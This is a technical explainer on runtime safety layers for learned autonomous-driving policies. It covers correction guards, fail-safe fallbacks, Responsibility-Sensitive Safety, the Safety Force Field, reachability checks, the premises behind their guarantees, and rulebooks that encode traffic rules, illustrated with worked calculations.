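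NVIDIA's newer pages are less specific. *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes a driving model paired with "independent safety checks", and the current product page mentions safeguards and runtime monitoring but not a second stack. It is unclear whether the design has changed or only the wording. None of these accounts states what makes the car switch to the fallback stack, how often it switches, or whether that stack relies on a stored map. All of them come from the company, and none includes a test of the car with and without the checks.

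### Correcting the command

```
proposal = policy(scene)                        # learned
limits   = bounds from the rules and the scene
return the command within limits that is closest to proposal
```

A correction keeps as much of the policy's proposal as the limits allow, whereas a veto discards all of it. Engineers often write the limits as a control barrier function, a number that is positive while the system is safe and reaches zero at the boundary of the safe region. The limits permit a command if it doesn't make the number fall too fast, and the allowed rate of fall shrinks to zero at the boundary. According to Jäger and colleagues, correction filters that solve an optimisation problem while the vehicle is moving can introduce chattering, in which the command switches rapidly back and forth.

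Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, attached a correcting layer to TransFuser v6, an imitation-trained model that combines camera, lidar and radar data. They left the model's weights unchanged. The layer, which they call a guard, acts on two numbers. The pedal command u runs from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle, and the steering command s runs from −1 to 1. Five rules limit them:

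| Rule | Limit |
|---|---|
| Collision on the planned path | no throttle, then braking as the gap becomes unsafe |
| Speed limit | less throttle or mild braking above an urban ceiling |
| Red light | braking to a stop if the car can no longer continue safely |
| Pedestrians | early braking for anyone in or about to enter the crossing corridor ahead |
| Steering stability | a smaller steering range at higher speed |

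The rules work from radar returns and the model's own object detections, bird's-eye map of the scene and planned waypoints. They use no stored map. The guard's code has no learned components, but most of its information comes from the network it is supposed to correct.

The collision rule first draws a corridor along the policy's planned waypoints and ignores obstacles outside it, so that the car doesn't brake for every parked car on a bend. For an obstacle inside the corridor that is standing still or moving with the traffic, the guard requires a gap of

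d = v²/(2a) − v₀²/(2a₀) + vδ

Here v and a are the car's speed and braking rate, v₀ and a₀ are those of the obstacle, and δ is the delay before the brakes act. The formula takes the car's stopping distance and subtracts the distance the obstacle will cover while braking. For an oncoming obstacle, the rule uses the closing speed and leaves out the obstacle's braking. The rule then converts the available gap into a speed from which the car could still stop.

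### A worked correction

The red-light rule shows how a distance becomes a limit on the pedals. The guard computes the highest speed from which the car can stop within the distance d to the stop line, less a buffer, and compares it with the current speed v:

v_stop = √(2 · a_brake · d)

g = (v_stop − v) / v_comfort, clipped to between −1 and 1

The pedal command u may not exceed g. The constant v_comfort sets how strongly the guard reacts to excess speed. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues give no values for the constants, so the numbers here are illustrative. If a_brake is 4 metres per second squared, v_comfort is 5 metres per second and d is 8 metres, then v_stop is √64 = 8 metres per second. At 10 metres per second, the bound is g = (8 − 10)/5 = −0.4, so the car must brake at 40% or more.

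Suppose the steering rule also limits s to between −0.2 and 0.2 at this speed, and the policy proposes mild throttle with a sharp turn, x₀ = (0.3, 0.3). The guard looks for the permitted command x* that minimises

½‖x − x₀‖²

The permitted command closest to the proposal is x* = (−0.4, 0.2), with a value of ½(0.7² + 0.1²) = 0.25. Each rule limits only one of the two numbers, so the calculation clips them separately. It always has an answer, because no bound goes below −1 and full braking therefore always satisfies the pedal limits.

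A series of permitted commands may still not stop the car safely. Stopping from 10 metres per second in 8 metres takes a deceleration of 6.25 metres per second squared, more than the 4 that the example assumed, and 40% braking may well provide less. The guard recalculates the bound at every step and requires more braking if the speed falls too slowly, and the buffer before the line provides some room. But the formula alone doesn't prove that the car will stop in time. A proof would have to cover the whole sequence of commands.

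Patiño Idarraga and colleagues also weight the red-light limit by the network's confidence that the light is red, so the car brakes less hard when the network is unsure. If they simply multiply the limit by the confidence, a confidence of 50% turns the −0.4 into −0.2. This avoids sudden stops for lights that aren't there, but it also lets the network's learned confidence loosen the limit.

### How well the guard worked

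Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard in the CARLA simulator on Fail2Drive, a benchmark of 200 short routes with 17 kinds of rare hazard. They ran each route three times. The routes form 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one uses familiar objects and layouts while the other changes their appearance and arrangement. The drop in score between them indicates how much the policy depended on familiar scenes.

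| | Familiar scenes, policy alone | Familiar scenes, with guard | Changed scenes, policy alone | Changed scenes, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Success rate (%) | 93.3 | 92.3 | 70.7 | 81.3 |
| Harmonic mean | 91.7 | 89.4 | 74.8 | 80.6 |

The driving score measures progress along the route with deductions for each violation, and the success rate is the share of routes completed without violations. The harmonic mean of the two favours balanced results. On the changed scenes, the guard raised the success rate by 10.6 percentage points, which is the 15% improvement in the paper's abstract. On the familiar scenes, it lowered performance slightly because it sometimes braked when the policy would have driven safely.

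With the guard switched on, collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, collisions with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. These percentages are consistent with 300 runs, so pedestrian collisions probably fell from 19 to 9, which is a large relative improvement on a small count. The cars also drove too slowly or ran out of time more often.

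Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran only the guarded version themselves and took the scores for the policy alone from the benchmark's public leaderboard. They used the same weights and test protocol, so the guard is the most likely cause of the difference, but running both versions on the same computers would have given better evidence.

A rule-based expert that reads the simulator's true state had a 95.3% success rate on the changed scenes, 14 percentage points above the guarded policy. Part of that gap may come from the expert's better information. The expert also plans its own route around an obstacle, while the guard can only brake or limit the steering. In one failure that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues describe, the policy planned a path into the oncoming lane. The guard stopped the car but could not propose a different path, so the run timed out.

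### What a bad proposal can still get past

Suppose a faulty policy steers the car into the alley from the cost-map example and straight towards the crates at E3, which the lidar has detected. A planner that chooses from a list drops that trajectory regardless of its learned score. A vetoing layer rejects it and either brakes or switches to a checked path along column C. A correcting layer brakes. All three stop the car from hitting the crates if their checks are right and the policy cannot influence those checks.

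Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard falls short because the policy can influence its limits. Its collision rule checks for obstacles near the waypoints that the policy planned. If the waypoints lead into column C while the steering command still points at column E, the crates can lie outside the corridor around the waypoints, and the rule may set no limit. Only a fault between the planned path and the command would produce this mismatch, but a bound has to cover faulty outputs too. In the notation from the definition of a bound, the permitted set depends on y as well as s. Engineers could close the gap by also checking the path that the steering command would produce.

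Vetoing complete trajectories leaves the fewest ways for a bad proposal to get through. The layer tests the same positions and speeds that the car will follow, and it doesn't need a separate explanation of the policy's plan. Choosing is equally strict if fixed code removes the forbidden trajectories before the learned ranking begins. Correcting can be just as strict in principle, but a correction to a single command has to account for where the following commands will take the car. When the layer corrects a whole trajectory, it has to search for a nearby permitted path, which can be hard when there is an obstacle in the middle of the road.

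Even strict limits on each action allow a policy to make a series of bad but permitted choices. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* points out that most such filters check for collisions and road boundaries, but not whether the vehicle can still complete its route and avoid restricted areas. A policy could pass every check and still drive into a closed street with no permitted way forward. A constraint layer can catch this only if its limits include the closure and the route.

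None of the three designs would stop the car in the alley if the lidar missed the crates, because the stored map shows nothing there either.

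## The conditional guarantee and its premises

A constraint layer that checks only the next motion can permit a series of motions that ends in a crash. For example, if a car is 10 metres from a wall and travelling towards it at 20 metres per second, a check of the next quarter of a second would find no collision, even though the brakes can no longer prevent one.

The layer can avoid this by accepting a motion only if it leaves the car with a safe fallback manoeuvre. *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Magdici and Althoff) describes a planner that plans for the most probable movements of other road users but always keeps an emergency manoeuvre that would stop the car without a collision. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff) uses this idea in a layer that works with any planner, and sketches a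 proof by induction that the layer keeps the car safe.

### Always keeping a safe fallback

```
plan = stay parked                          # a safe place to start
in every planning cycle:
    proposal  = policy(scene)               # learned
    candidate = first part of proposal, then a fallback
    if candidate passes every check: plan = candidate
    follow plan
```

At the start, the car stands in a safe place and its fallback is to stay there. Suppose that in some later cycle the car is following a plan that ends in a safe stop, and the policy proposes a new candidate. If the candidate passes the checks, the car has the fallback that the candidate includes. If it fails, the car continues with the old plan and its safe stop. In both cases the car enters the next cycle with a safe fallback, and the same reasoning applies to every later cycle.

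A fallback plan must still be safe when the car needs it, even if the traffic has changed since it was made. The layer therefore checks each fallback against everything other road users might do within assumed limits, not just what they will probably do.

A fallback plan can avoid collisions for five seconds and still end with the car too close to an obstacle and moving too fast to stop in time. Pek and Althoff therefore also require the plan to end in an "invariably safe set", which contains only states from which the car can avoid collisions indefinitely. In separate work, they showed how to compute a slightly smaller version of this set quickly enough to use while driving.

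Fixed code must check the fallback, but other software can generate it. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a design in which each component that plans a manoeuvre also supplies a fallback, and a separate verifier tests that fallback against the worst-case positions of other traffic. Pek and Althoff nevertheless avoid machine learning for the fallback, because the software that generates it must finish on time and be auditable.

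The control barrier functions described earlier serve the same purpose, because they keep the car inside a safe region. Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, permits a command u in state x only if

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γh(x)

where h is the barrier function, ḣ is its rate of change and γ is a positive constant. Wang put a layer of this kind around a motorway planner trained by reinforcement learning. In simulation, the planner caused no accidents even while it was still learning, and it reached its goal as often as it did without the layer.

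### Stopping distance

For a stationary hazard such as a wall, the check comes down to whether the car can stop in time. Let v be the car's speed, r its reaction time and b the rate at which it brakes. The car covers v·r before the brakes act. It then needs v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, and so covers another v²/(2b). The total is

d = v·r + v²/(2b)

At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the car covers 10 metres before it brakes and 50 metres while braking, or 60 metres in all. At 10 metres per second, it needs 17.5 metres to stop.

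Suppose a faulty policy holds the car at 20 metres per second towards a mapped wall 100 metres away, and the layer checks a new proposal every tenth of a second. The car moves two metres between checks. The layer accepts the first 20 proposals because each leaves the car at least 60 metres from the wall. It rejects the 21st, which would leave 58 metres, and the car brakes to a stop just short of the wall, though a real layer would add a margin.

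The formula also gives a top speed for any detection distance. With the same reaction time and brakes, a car that can detect obstacles only 30 metres ahead must stay below about 13.6 metres per second. A stored map can help because the calculation can include a mapped wall round a bend before any sensor could detect it, but it can include unmapped obstacles only once the sensors detect them.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

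Keeping a full stopping distance from every moving car would be excessive, because the car in front also needs some distance to stop. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, allow for this in a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

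d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f))

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and it must then brake at b_r or more. The front car may brake at up to b_f. The first three terms are the rear car's stopping distance if it accelerates as hard as allowed during the response time and then brakes as gently as allowed. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance. For a wall, v_f is zero, so the last term is zero.

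Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to the theory, cites example values of 0.3 seconds for ρ and 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b_r and b_f. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, then

d = 6 + 0.09 + 53.05 − 25 ≈ 34.1 metres

The result depends heavily on how hard the front car might brake:

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Required gap |
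|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 34.1 m |
| 10 m/s² | 39.1 m |
| no limit | 59.1 m |

If the layer assumes the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and it brakes at 10 m/s², the gap is five metres too short. The rear car then hits the front car at about 6 metres per second unless it brakes harder than 4 m/s². Assuming no limit on the front car's braking would remove this risk, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that every car would then have to treat the one ahead as stationary, which normal traffic does not allow. They want regulators to set the values because the rear car cannot determine what brakes the front car has.

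Once the gap becomes too small, the rear car must respond within ρ and then brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the one ahead, provided the front car brakes no harder than b_f and doesn't reverse. A car in traffic computes a limit for each vehicle around it and obeys the strictest. These limits never conflict because none of them requires a car to speed up. If a car also had to accelerate away from fast traffic behind it, it might have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

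RSS can't guarantee that the car will never be in a collision, because a car with traffic on all sides can't escape if another driver steers into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim to ensure only that the car never causes an accident. Hasuo makes a similar exception for a front car that a comet stops instantly. A more realistic example is a front car that runs into a stationary lorry, which stops it much faster than its brakes could. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* makes the same limited claim for any driving policy, saying that with RSS applied, the car "will never cause an accident".

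### The Safety Force Field

NVIDIA's Safety Force Field treats braking and steering together, so it can also handle crossing paths and lane changes. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) defines a safety procedure for each road user, usually to brake firmly and stop moving sideways. A road user's claimed set is everywhere it could be at each future moment if it brakes at any rate between the minimum the procedure requires and the hardest physically possible. A wall's claimed set is its own position at all times.

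When two claimed sets are about to overlap, both road users must apply their safety procedures or do something that reduces the overlap at least as much. For example, suppose two cars approach each other in a single lane, each at 20 metres per second, and the procedure requires both to brake at 4 metres per second squared. Each needs 50 metres to stop, so both must be braking by the time they are 100 metres apart.

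The proof is by contradiction. A claimed set never grows while its road user follows the procedure. If two sets overlapped, both road users would already have begun their procedures, after which neither set could have grown into the other. The sets therefore never overlap, and since each vehicle is always inside its own set, the vehicles never collide.

This proof holds only if both road users follow the procedure. If the oncoming driver in the example does not brake, the car stops after 50 metres but the oncoming car can still hit it. For road users who may not be paying attention, such as children, NVIDIA can replace the procedure with the assumption that they may run in any direction as fast as they can. The method also assumes that there may be unseen road users at blind corners and behind parked vehicles. The basic rules leave out reaction time, so each developer has to add a margin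 for it. With a half-second delay, the two cars in the example would have to react while still 120 metres apart.

Unlike the other methods, the Safety Force Field leaves out traffic rules, because Nistér and colleagues don't want basic collision avoidance to depend on a traffic light, road sign or map that the car may have misread. The layer would still brake for a wall that the sensors detect, even if the stored map was wrong. But it would also let the car drive through a red light into an empty junction, or down a closed road with no physical barrier, so NVIDIA handles such rules in a separate layer. At high speed the safety procedure also follows the shape of the lane, so the layer still needs some information about the road.

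Nistér and colleagues suggest handling perception errors by running the calculation on three separate perception systems and permitting what the majority permits. This works if one system misses a wall or misclassifies it. If two of them make the same mistake, the layer permits the car to drive into the wall.

### Checking with reachable sets

A third method makes fewer assumptions about what other drivers will do. A reachable set contains every state that a road user could be in at a given time, given its current state and the limits on its motion. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, used such sets to check a car's plan while it was driving. The plan passes if

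O_ego(t) ∩ O_others(t) = ∅ for every time t in the plan

where O_ego(t) is all the space that the car itself might occupy at time t, allowing for sensor noise and disturbances, and O_others(t) is all the space that other road users might occupy.

Reachable sets grow quickly. A car that starts at 10 metres per second, never reverses, and brakes or accelerates at up to 8 metres per second squared will be between 6 and 14 metres further along after one second, and between 6 and 36 metres after two. Within a few seconds, the sets could cover the whole road and the layer would reject every plan.

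Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, keep the sets small in two ways. They check only the first part of the policy's plan and a short fallback that follows it. They also assume that other vehicles keep within a maximum acceleration, do not reverse, do not accelerate above a set speed and do not move into a lane for oncoming traffic. If a vehicle violates one of these assumptions, the layer drops that assumption for that vehicle only.

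*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls its guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others do only what traffic rules allow. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for relying on common-sense rules that other drivers may not follow. Their own method also relies on drivers following rules, although it responds when a particular driver breaks one.

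Pek and Althoff tested how often such a layer would intervene, using recordings from four drives by a human driver between Munich and a nearby town. In the drive with the most interventions, the layer would have rejected the driver's current motion in 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%). They reviewed each case and judged about half of the interventions justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the car ahead. Most of the unjustified ones occurred because the layer had no right-of-way rules and expected other cars to move when they should have waited. In another case, a car turned into a parking area outside the map, and the layer assumed the car could drive anywhere. These mistakes made the layer too cautious, but they show that its predictions of moving traffic can depend on the map.

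### The premises

The three methods calculate different distances, but a layer that uses any of them to enforce mapped hazards and traffic rules needs the same premises:

1. Every relevant hazard appears in the map or the current detections.
2. The layer has each hazard in the right place relative to the car.
3. Each hazard has a class that forbids driving into it.
4. The code states the rules correctly.
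5. Other road users stay within the assumed limits.
6. The brakes and tyres perform at least as well as the model predicts.
7. The car has a safe fallback when it starts, and stopping leaves it somewhere it can safely remain.
8. No command reaches the steering, motor or brakes without passing the check.

The first three premises are about information. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view, and they take each obstacle's type from the car's perception software. A layer that relies on the stored map instead depends on a closed-world assumption, which is that anything the map does not show is not there. A map can omit or misplace a hazard, and perception software can detect a hazard but classify it as harmless.

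Machine-checked proof can help with the fourth premise. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to show that the RSS rules for cars in a line prevent collisions. It then turned the checked model into code in a way that preserved the proof. Even a short formula is worth checking this way, because *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) reports that an engineer at a car-parts company found a small error in the original derivation of the RSS distance.

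A correct formula can also be applied where it does not hold. The RSS formula applies only if the front vehicle can brake harder than the rear one does. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second brakes at 8 metres per second squared behind a lorry travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, and ignore the reaction time. The formula gives a safe gap of 6.25 metres, based on where the two vehicles stop. But the car gets 12.5 metres closer before it slows to the lorry's speed, so with that gap it would hit the lorry while both were still moving. Pek and Althoff use a second formula for such cases.

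The rules also have to cover the car's situation. Hasuo notes that engineers prove RSS rules one scenario at a time and that the number of scenarios is huge. He suggests leaving any scenario without a rule to the main controller. This is practical, but the guarantee does not apply in those scenarios, and the car again depends on the learned policy. Traffic rules with exceptions are even harder to write as code.

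The fifth premise can fail while the car is carrying out a plan that has passed the check. A driver who had stayed within the limits may suddenly accelerate while the car is overtaking. *Enhancing motion safety by identifying safety-critical passageways* therefore divides a plan into sections where the car stays safe indefinitely and critical passages where its safety depends on its assumptions about others. The planner can then make the critical passages as short as possible. Wang's layer instead loosens its limits when another driver cuts in illegally, and tries to restore a safe gap as soon as possible.

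Small errors in the sixth premise can matter a great deal. In the stopping-distance example, the car begins its fallback 60 metres from the wall and expects to brake at 4 metres per second squared. If the road is wet and it manages only 3, it needs about 77 metres to stop and hits the wall at 10 metres per second, about half its original speed. Reaction time matters too. Wang simplifies the calculation by assuming no reaction time and equal brakes for both cars. Under those assumptions, two cars at the same speed need no gap, so a layer for real roads could not use them.

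The seventh premise depends on both whether the car can stop and where it stops. A car that avoids one collision by stopping on a railway crossing may still be in another. The car may also have no permitted motion, for example after another road user has broken the rules.

The eighth premise is that the policy can reach the controls only through the layer, and that the controller follows the trajectory the layer approved. A test mode that bypasses the layer, for example, would violate this premise. Pek and colleagues put their layer between the planner and the controller, and store the last approved fallback in a separate backup memory. The controller can then still follow that fallback if the computer fails, including the part that runs the layer.

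### No premise about the policy

None of the eight premises is about the policy's training data, its weights or how well it drives. This is the main strength of the argument, because the policy is the part engineers are least able to predict. The car has a fallback whether the layer accepts a good proposal or rejects a bad one.

Pek and Althoff tested this on a BMW with a deliberately bad planner, which chose speeds and side-to-side swerves at random, although the car could physically follow every trajectory. In one test, the car accelerated to about 10 metres per second towards a foam dummy car. After seven seconds the layer switched to the fallback, and the car stopped directly in front of the dummy. Pek and Althoff report that the car remained safe in all 127 test drives. The scenes were simple, and some of the moving obstacles existed only in the software, so the drives tested the argument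 under conditions where most of the premises held.

Developers can also retrain the policy without proving the guarantee again. If they relied on test driving alone to show that the policy is safe, they would have to start again after any change to the planning software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for one fatal accident per billion hours, a thousandth of the rate they estimate for human drivers in the United States. A fleet would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show statistically that it meets this target.

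The guarantee does not remove the need for statistics, however. If it holds whenever all eight premises do, then

P(car causes a collision) ≤ P(premise 1 fails) + … + P(premise 8 fails)

If the eight premises equally shared a target of one failure per billion hours, each could fail only once in eight billion hours. This is stricter than necessary, since most failures would not cause a collision, let alone a death. But engineers still need evidence that the failures are rare. For sensing errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would provide enough evidence if the car combines independent sensing systems. That figure depends on the systems not failing together, but systems that share a map or similar training data might well fail together.

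The policy can also undermine the premises if the layer gets its information from the policy, as the simulated guard described earlier did. Whether the first three premises hold then depends partly on the policy.

A well-trained policy makes the car safer even behind a correct constraint layer with independent information, because it can prevent a crash when a premise fails. A cautious policy might start to brake 80 metres from the wall, while a bad one keeps going until the layer intervenes at 60. On the wet road, where the car needs 77 metres to stop, the cautious policy stops in time and the bad one crashes. The guarantee is the same for both policies because it covers only the case where the brakes work as expected. Pek and Althoff's layer intervenes at the last safe moment by design, to avoid unnecessary braking, so a bad policy will regularly use up the whole margin.

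### Drones and software agents

The induction argument also applies outside driving, provided that the agent's state changes by a limited amount between checks, there is a way to tell which states are dangerous, and there is a safe state the agent can always reach.

A drone in a mapped space meets these conditions in much the same way as a car. If it flies at 10 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 12 metres to stop and hover. It has to keep that distance from obstacles in three dimensions, and the layer has to allow for wind as well as braking. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) cites a 2015 application of the idea to unmanned aircraft, which checks their trajectories in flight using safe regions computed in advance.

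Hovering is only a temporary fallback, because the battery runs down. The layer must therefore accept a motion only if the drone could still reach a safe landing site afterwards, so it has to account for the remaining charge. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover, so its fallback might be to fly in a circle. At 20 metres per second with a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, that circle is 160 metres across, and the map has to show enough clear air for all of it.

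The argument is much harder to apply to a software agent, such as a language model that edits files, runs commands and sends messages. A car 60 metres from a wall will be about 58 metres away a tenth of a second later, so the layer can detect the danger as it approaches. No similar measurement shows how close an agent is to leaking a password or deleting the wrong records. One command can take it from a harmless state to irreversible damage, and whether a command is harmful may depend on facts outside it, such as whether anyone has a backup.

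Software agents often have no safe way to stop either. An agent that stops after sending a message cannot take it back. If it stops halfway through moving records from one database to another, it may leave both unusable. Some systems do provide a fallback. For example, many databases can group several changes into a transaction and undo them all if one fails, but this works only for changes inside the database.

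The induction works well when the limit is on something that fixed code can count. Suppose an agent may spend up to 1,000 euros. The layer starts with a total of zero and accepts a payment only if the new total would be 1,000 or less. Its fallback is to refuse all further payments, which is always possible. The agent cannot exceed the limit as long as every payment goes through the layer, although it could still send the whole amount to a fraudster. An agent that can write and run its own code may have ways to pay that bypass the layer.

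## Writing traffic rules as constraints

The conditional guarantee holds only if the code encodes the traffic rules correctly. Legislators write those rules for human drivers, so engineers have to turn them into tests that a program can run on a list of positions and speeds.

### From a sentence to a test

Engineers often write the tests in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true and when. In the table below, G means "at every moment of the trajectory", O₁₀ means "at some moment in the last ten seconds", and the arrow means "if, then".

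| Rule | In words | Formula | Map data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | never exceed the limit | G(v ≤ v_max) | a limit for each piece of lane |
| Solid centre line | keep the whole car on its own side | G(gap > 0) | the line's points and its type, "solid" |
| Stop line at a stop sign | stop at the line before crossing it | G(crossing → O₁₀(standing at the line)) | the line's end points, its lane and its sign |

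The gap is the distance from the car's left side to the centre line. "Standing at the line" also needs a definition, such as a speed below 0.1 metres per second within a metre of the line. The rule needs the ten-second window because otherwise any earlier stop at the same line would satisfy it.

Suppose the policy proposes this trajectory towards a stop sign, on a road with a limit of 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second):

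| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front bumper to stop line (m) | 17 | 8.5 | 3 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Speed (m/s) | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Gap to centre line (m) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The trajectory obeys the speed limit and stays on its own side of the centre line, but it fails the stop-line test because the car crosses the line without slowing below 1 metre per second. Aurora mentions rolling through stop signs as a common human habit, which a policy trained on human driving would tend to copy. The code also has to check movement between samples, because in the table the bumper is before the line at three seconds and past it at four, but never on it.

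Huang and colleagues use a version called Signal Temporal Logic, which returns a margin as well as a pass or fail. For a rule that must hold at every moment, the margin is the smallest value anywhere on the trajectory, which in this example is 3.9 metres per second for the speed limit and 0.4 metres for the centre line. A negative margin means a violation. A constraint layer can discard every trajectory with a negative margin, or a planner can include the margin in its objective, which has the weaknesses of penalties described earlier.

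A constraint that is easy to write can still contain the wrong number. *DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) limits a simulated car's speed to 13.9 metres per second and keeps it at least 10 metres from the vehicle in front. With Hasuo's example values, the RSS formula requires about 18.5 metres between two cars at that speed, so a planner could satisfy both constraints in *DRIVE* and still follow more closely than RSS allows.

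### Rules fixed by place and rules that depend on events

Speed-limit and centre-line rules depend only on the car's position and motion. Engineers can enter them in the map before the drive, and a cost map can represent them as speed zones and banned cells. The map can also supply the position of a stop line, but the safety layer must keep its own record of whether the car has just stopped there.

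Other rules depend on what other road users do. Huang and colleagues base their rule for following distance on the German traffic code and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. It requires a safe gap to any vehicle ahead in the same lane unless that vehicle has just cut in. After a cut-in, the car has a set time to restore the gap. Without this exception, another driver could make the car break the rule by pulling in front of it. To apply the exception, the layer has to record when the cut-in began.

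Huang and colleagues' rule against driving faster than traffic to the left has exceptions for congestion, slow-moving traffic and queues. A program needs a threshold for what counts as slow-moving, whereas a human driver can use judgment. They left out some exceptions involving ramps and broad lane markings because their recordings contained neither. This is reasonable for an experiment, but on a motorway with ramps the shortened rule would forbid some motions that the full rule allows.

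They also had to interpret the German no-overtaking sign, which they took to mean that a car must be in the rightmost lane at the sign. This is easier to test than a ban on overtaking, but a car alone in the left lane would violate it without overtaking anyone. A theorem prover wouldn't detect this difference, because it only checks that the code satisfies the formula, not that the formula matches the law.

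### A lorry parked across the lane

Suppose a parked lorry blocks the car's lane on a road with a solid centre line. A hard limit on crossing the line would leave the car and the traffic behind it stuck.

The obvious remedy is an exception that allows the car to cross the line when its lane is blocked:

G(crossing the centre line → lane blocked)

If a rule lets the vehicle enter the oncoming lane to pass a blockage, and the code counts any stationary vehicle ahead as a blockage, the policy may drive past a whole queue at a red light. A false detection of an obstacle would also allow it to cross. The limit then has little effect where a policy that avoids waiting would be most likely to break it.

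A narrower exception could require that the lorry has stood still for at least 30 seconds, that it isn't part of a queue, and that the oncoming lane is clear for long enough. Suppose the car needs 40 metres of the oncoming lane to get round the lorry and drives at 5 metres per second. It spends eight seconds in that lane, and an oncoming car at 14 metres per second covers 112 metres in that time. The car therefore needs at least 152 metres of clear road ahead. If the lorry blocks its view beyond 100 metres, the car still has to wait.

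The stored map can supply the line and the shape of the road, but all three conditions depend on live information. The 30-second condition also needs a timer that keeps running if a passing van briefly hides the lorry.

### Ranked rules

Engineers can also rank the rules instead of writing exceptions to them. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe this method in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They used it for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, then owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv.

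In a rulebook, each rule is a function that assigns every possible outcome a violation score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance. An outcome includes the movements of the car and all other road users. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the score could be the time the car spends above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. A car that has to break the limit would then break it as little as possible.

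The rules also have an order of priority, which can leave some pairs of rules unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. When the order ranks every pair, this is the strict priority ordering described earlier. A rulebook has no forbidden outcomes, because sometimes every outcome is bad and the car still has to choose one.

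Censi and colleagues apply this to a car with an obstacle ahead and four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: stay behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b: pass within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c: pass over the boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| d: take a longer path over the boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 |

They rank the rule against being blocked highest and path length lowest, and leave staying in the lane and clearance unranked relative to each other. Path a is then the worst, and c is better than d because it is shorter. Neither b nor c is better than the other, because each breaks a rule that the other obeys. The car takes b if staying in the lane ranks above clearance, and c if the order is reversed.

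The parked lorry fills the whole lane, so b is impossible and the car takes c, crossing the solid line, under either ranking. The ranking also needs a rule against collisions at the top, so that if a van is approaching, the car waits for it to pass before crossing. If the rule against crossing the solid line ranked above the rule against being blocked, the car would stay behind the lorry.

However, the ranking doesn't solve the problem of the queue. A car waiting at a red light is also blocked, so under the same rulebook it would cross the solid line as soon as the oncoming lane was clear. Scoring the blockage by the length of the delay doesn't help, because under a strict ordering even a tenth of a second saved would justify crossing. Engineers have to define the blockage rule so that its score stays at zero in a queue and for the first minute or so behind a lorry. They make much the same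 judgements in this scoring function as they would in writing the narrow exception.

### Who sets the ranking

Censi and colleagues say that, ideally, national regulations based on public debate would set the priorities, and developers would resolve whatever the regulations left open. Without such regulations, developers have to set the priorities themselves. Huang and colleagues ranked their three rules, putting safe distance first because it prevents collisions, the no-overtaking rule second, and the rule about traffic to the left last.

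The order of the rules can determine who gets hurt. In another of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car can't avoid hitting either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. They give avoiding at-fault collisions priority over avoiding other collisions, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. A rulebook that gave priority to minimizing the energy transferred to human bodies could lead to a different choice. Traffic law may determine who is at fault, but that doesn't mean fault should matter more than injury.

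A ranking is also hard to extend. Censi and colleagues show that a new rule is certain to preserve the existing order only if it ranks below all the others. If engineers add a rule about school buses near the top of a finished rulebook, it could change any choice that the lower rules used to decide, so the engineers have to check those choices again.

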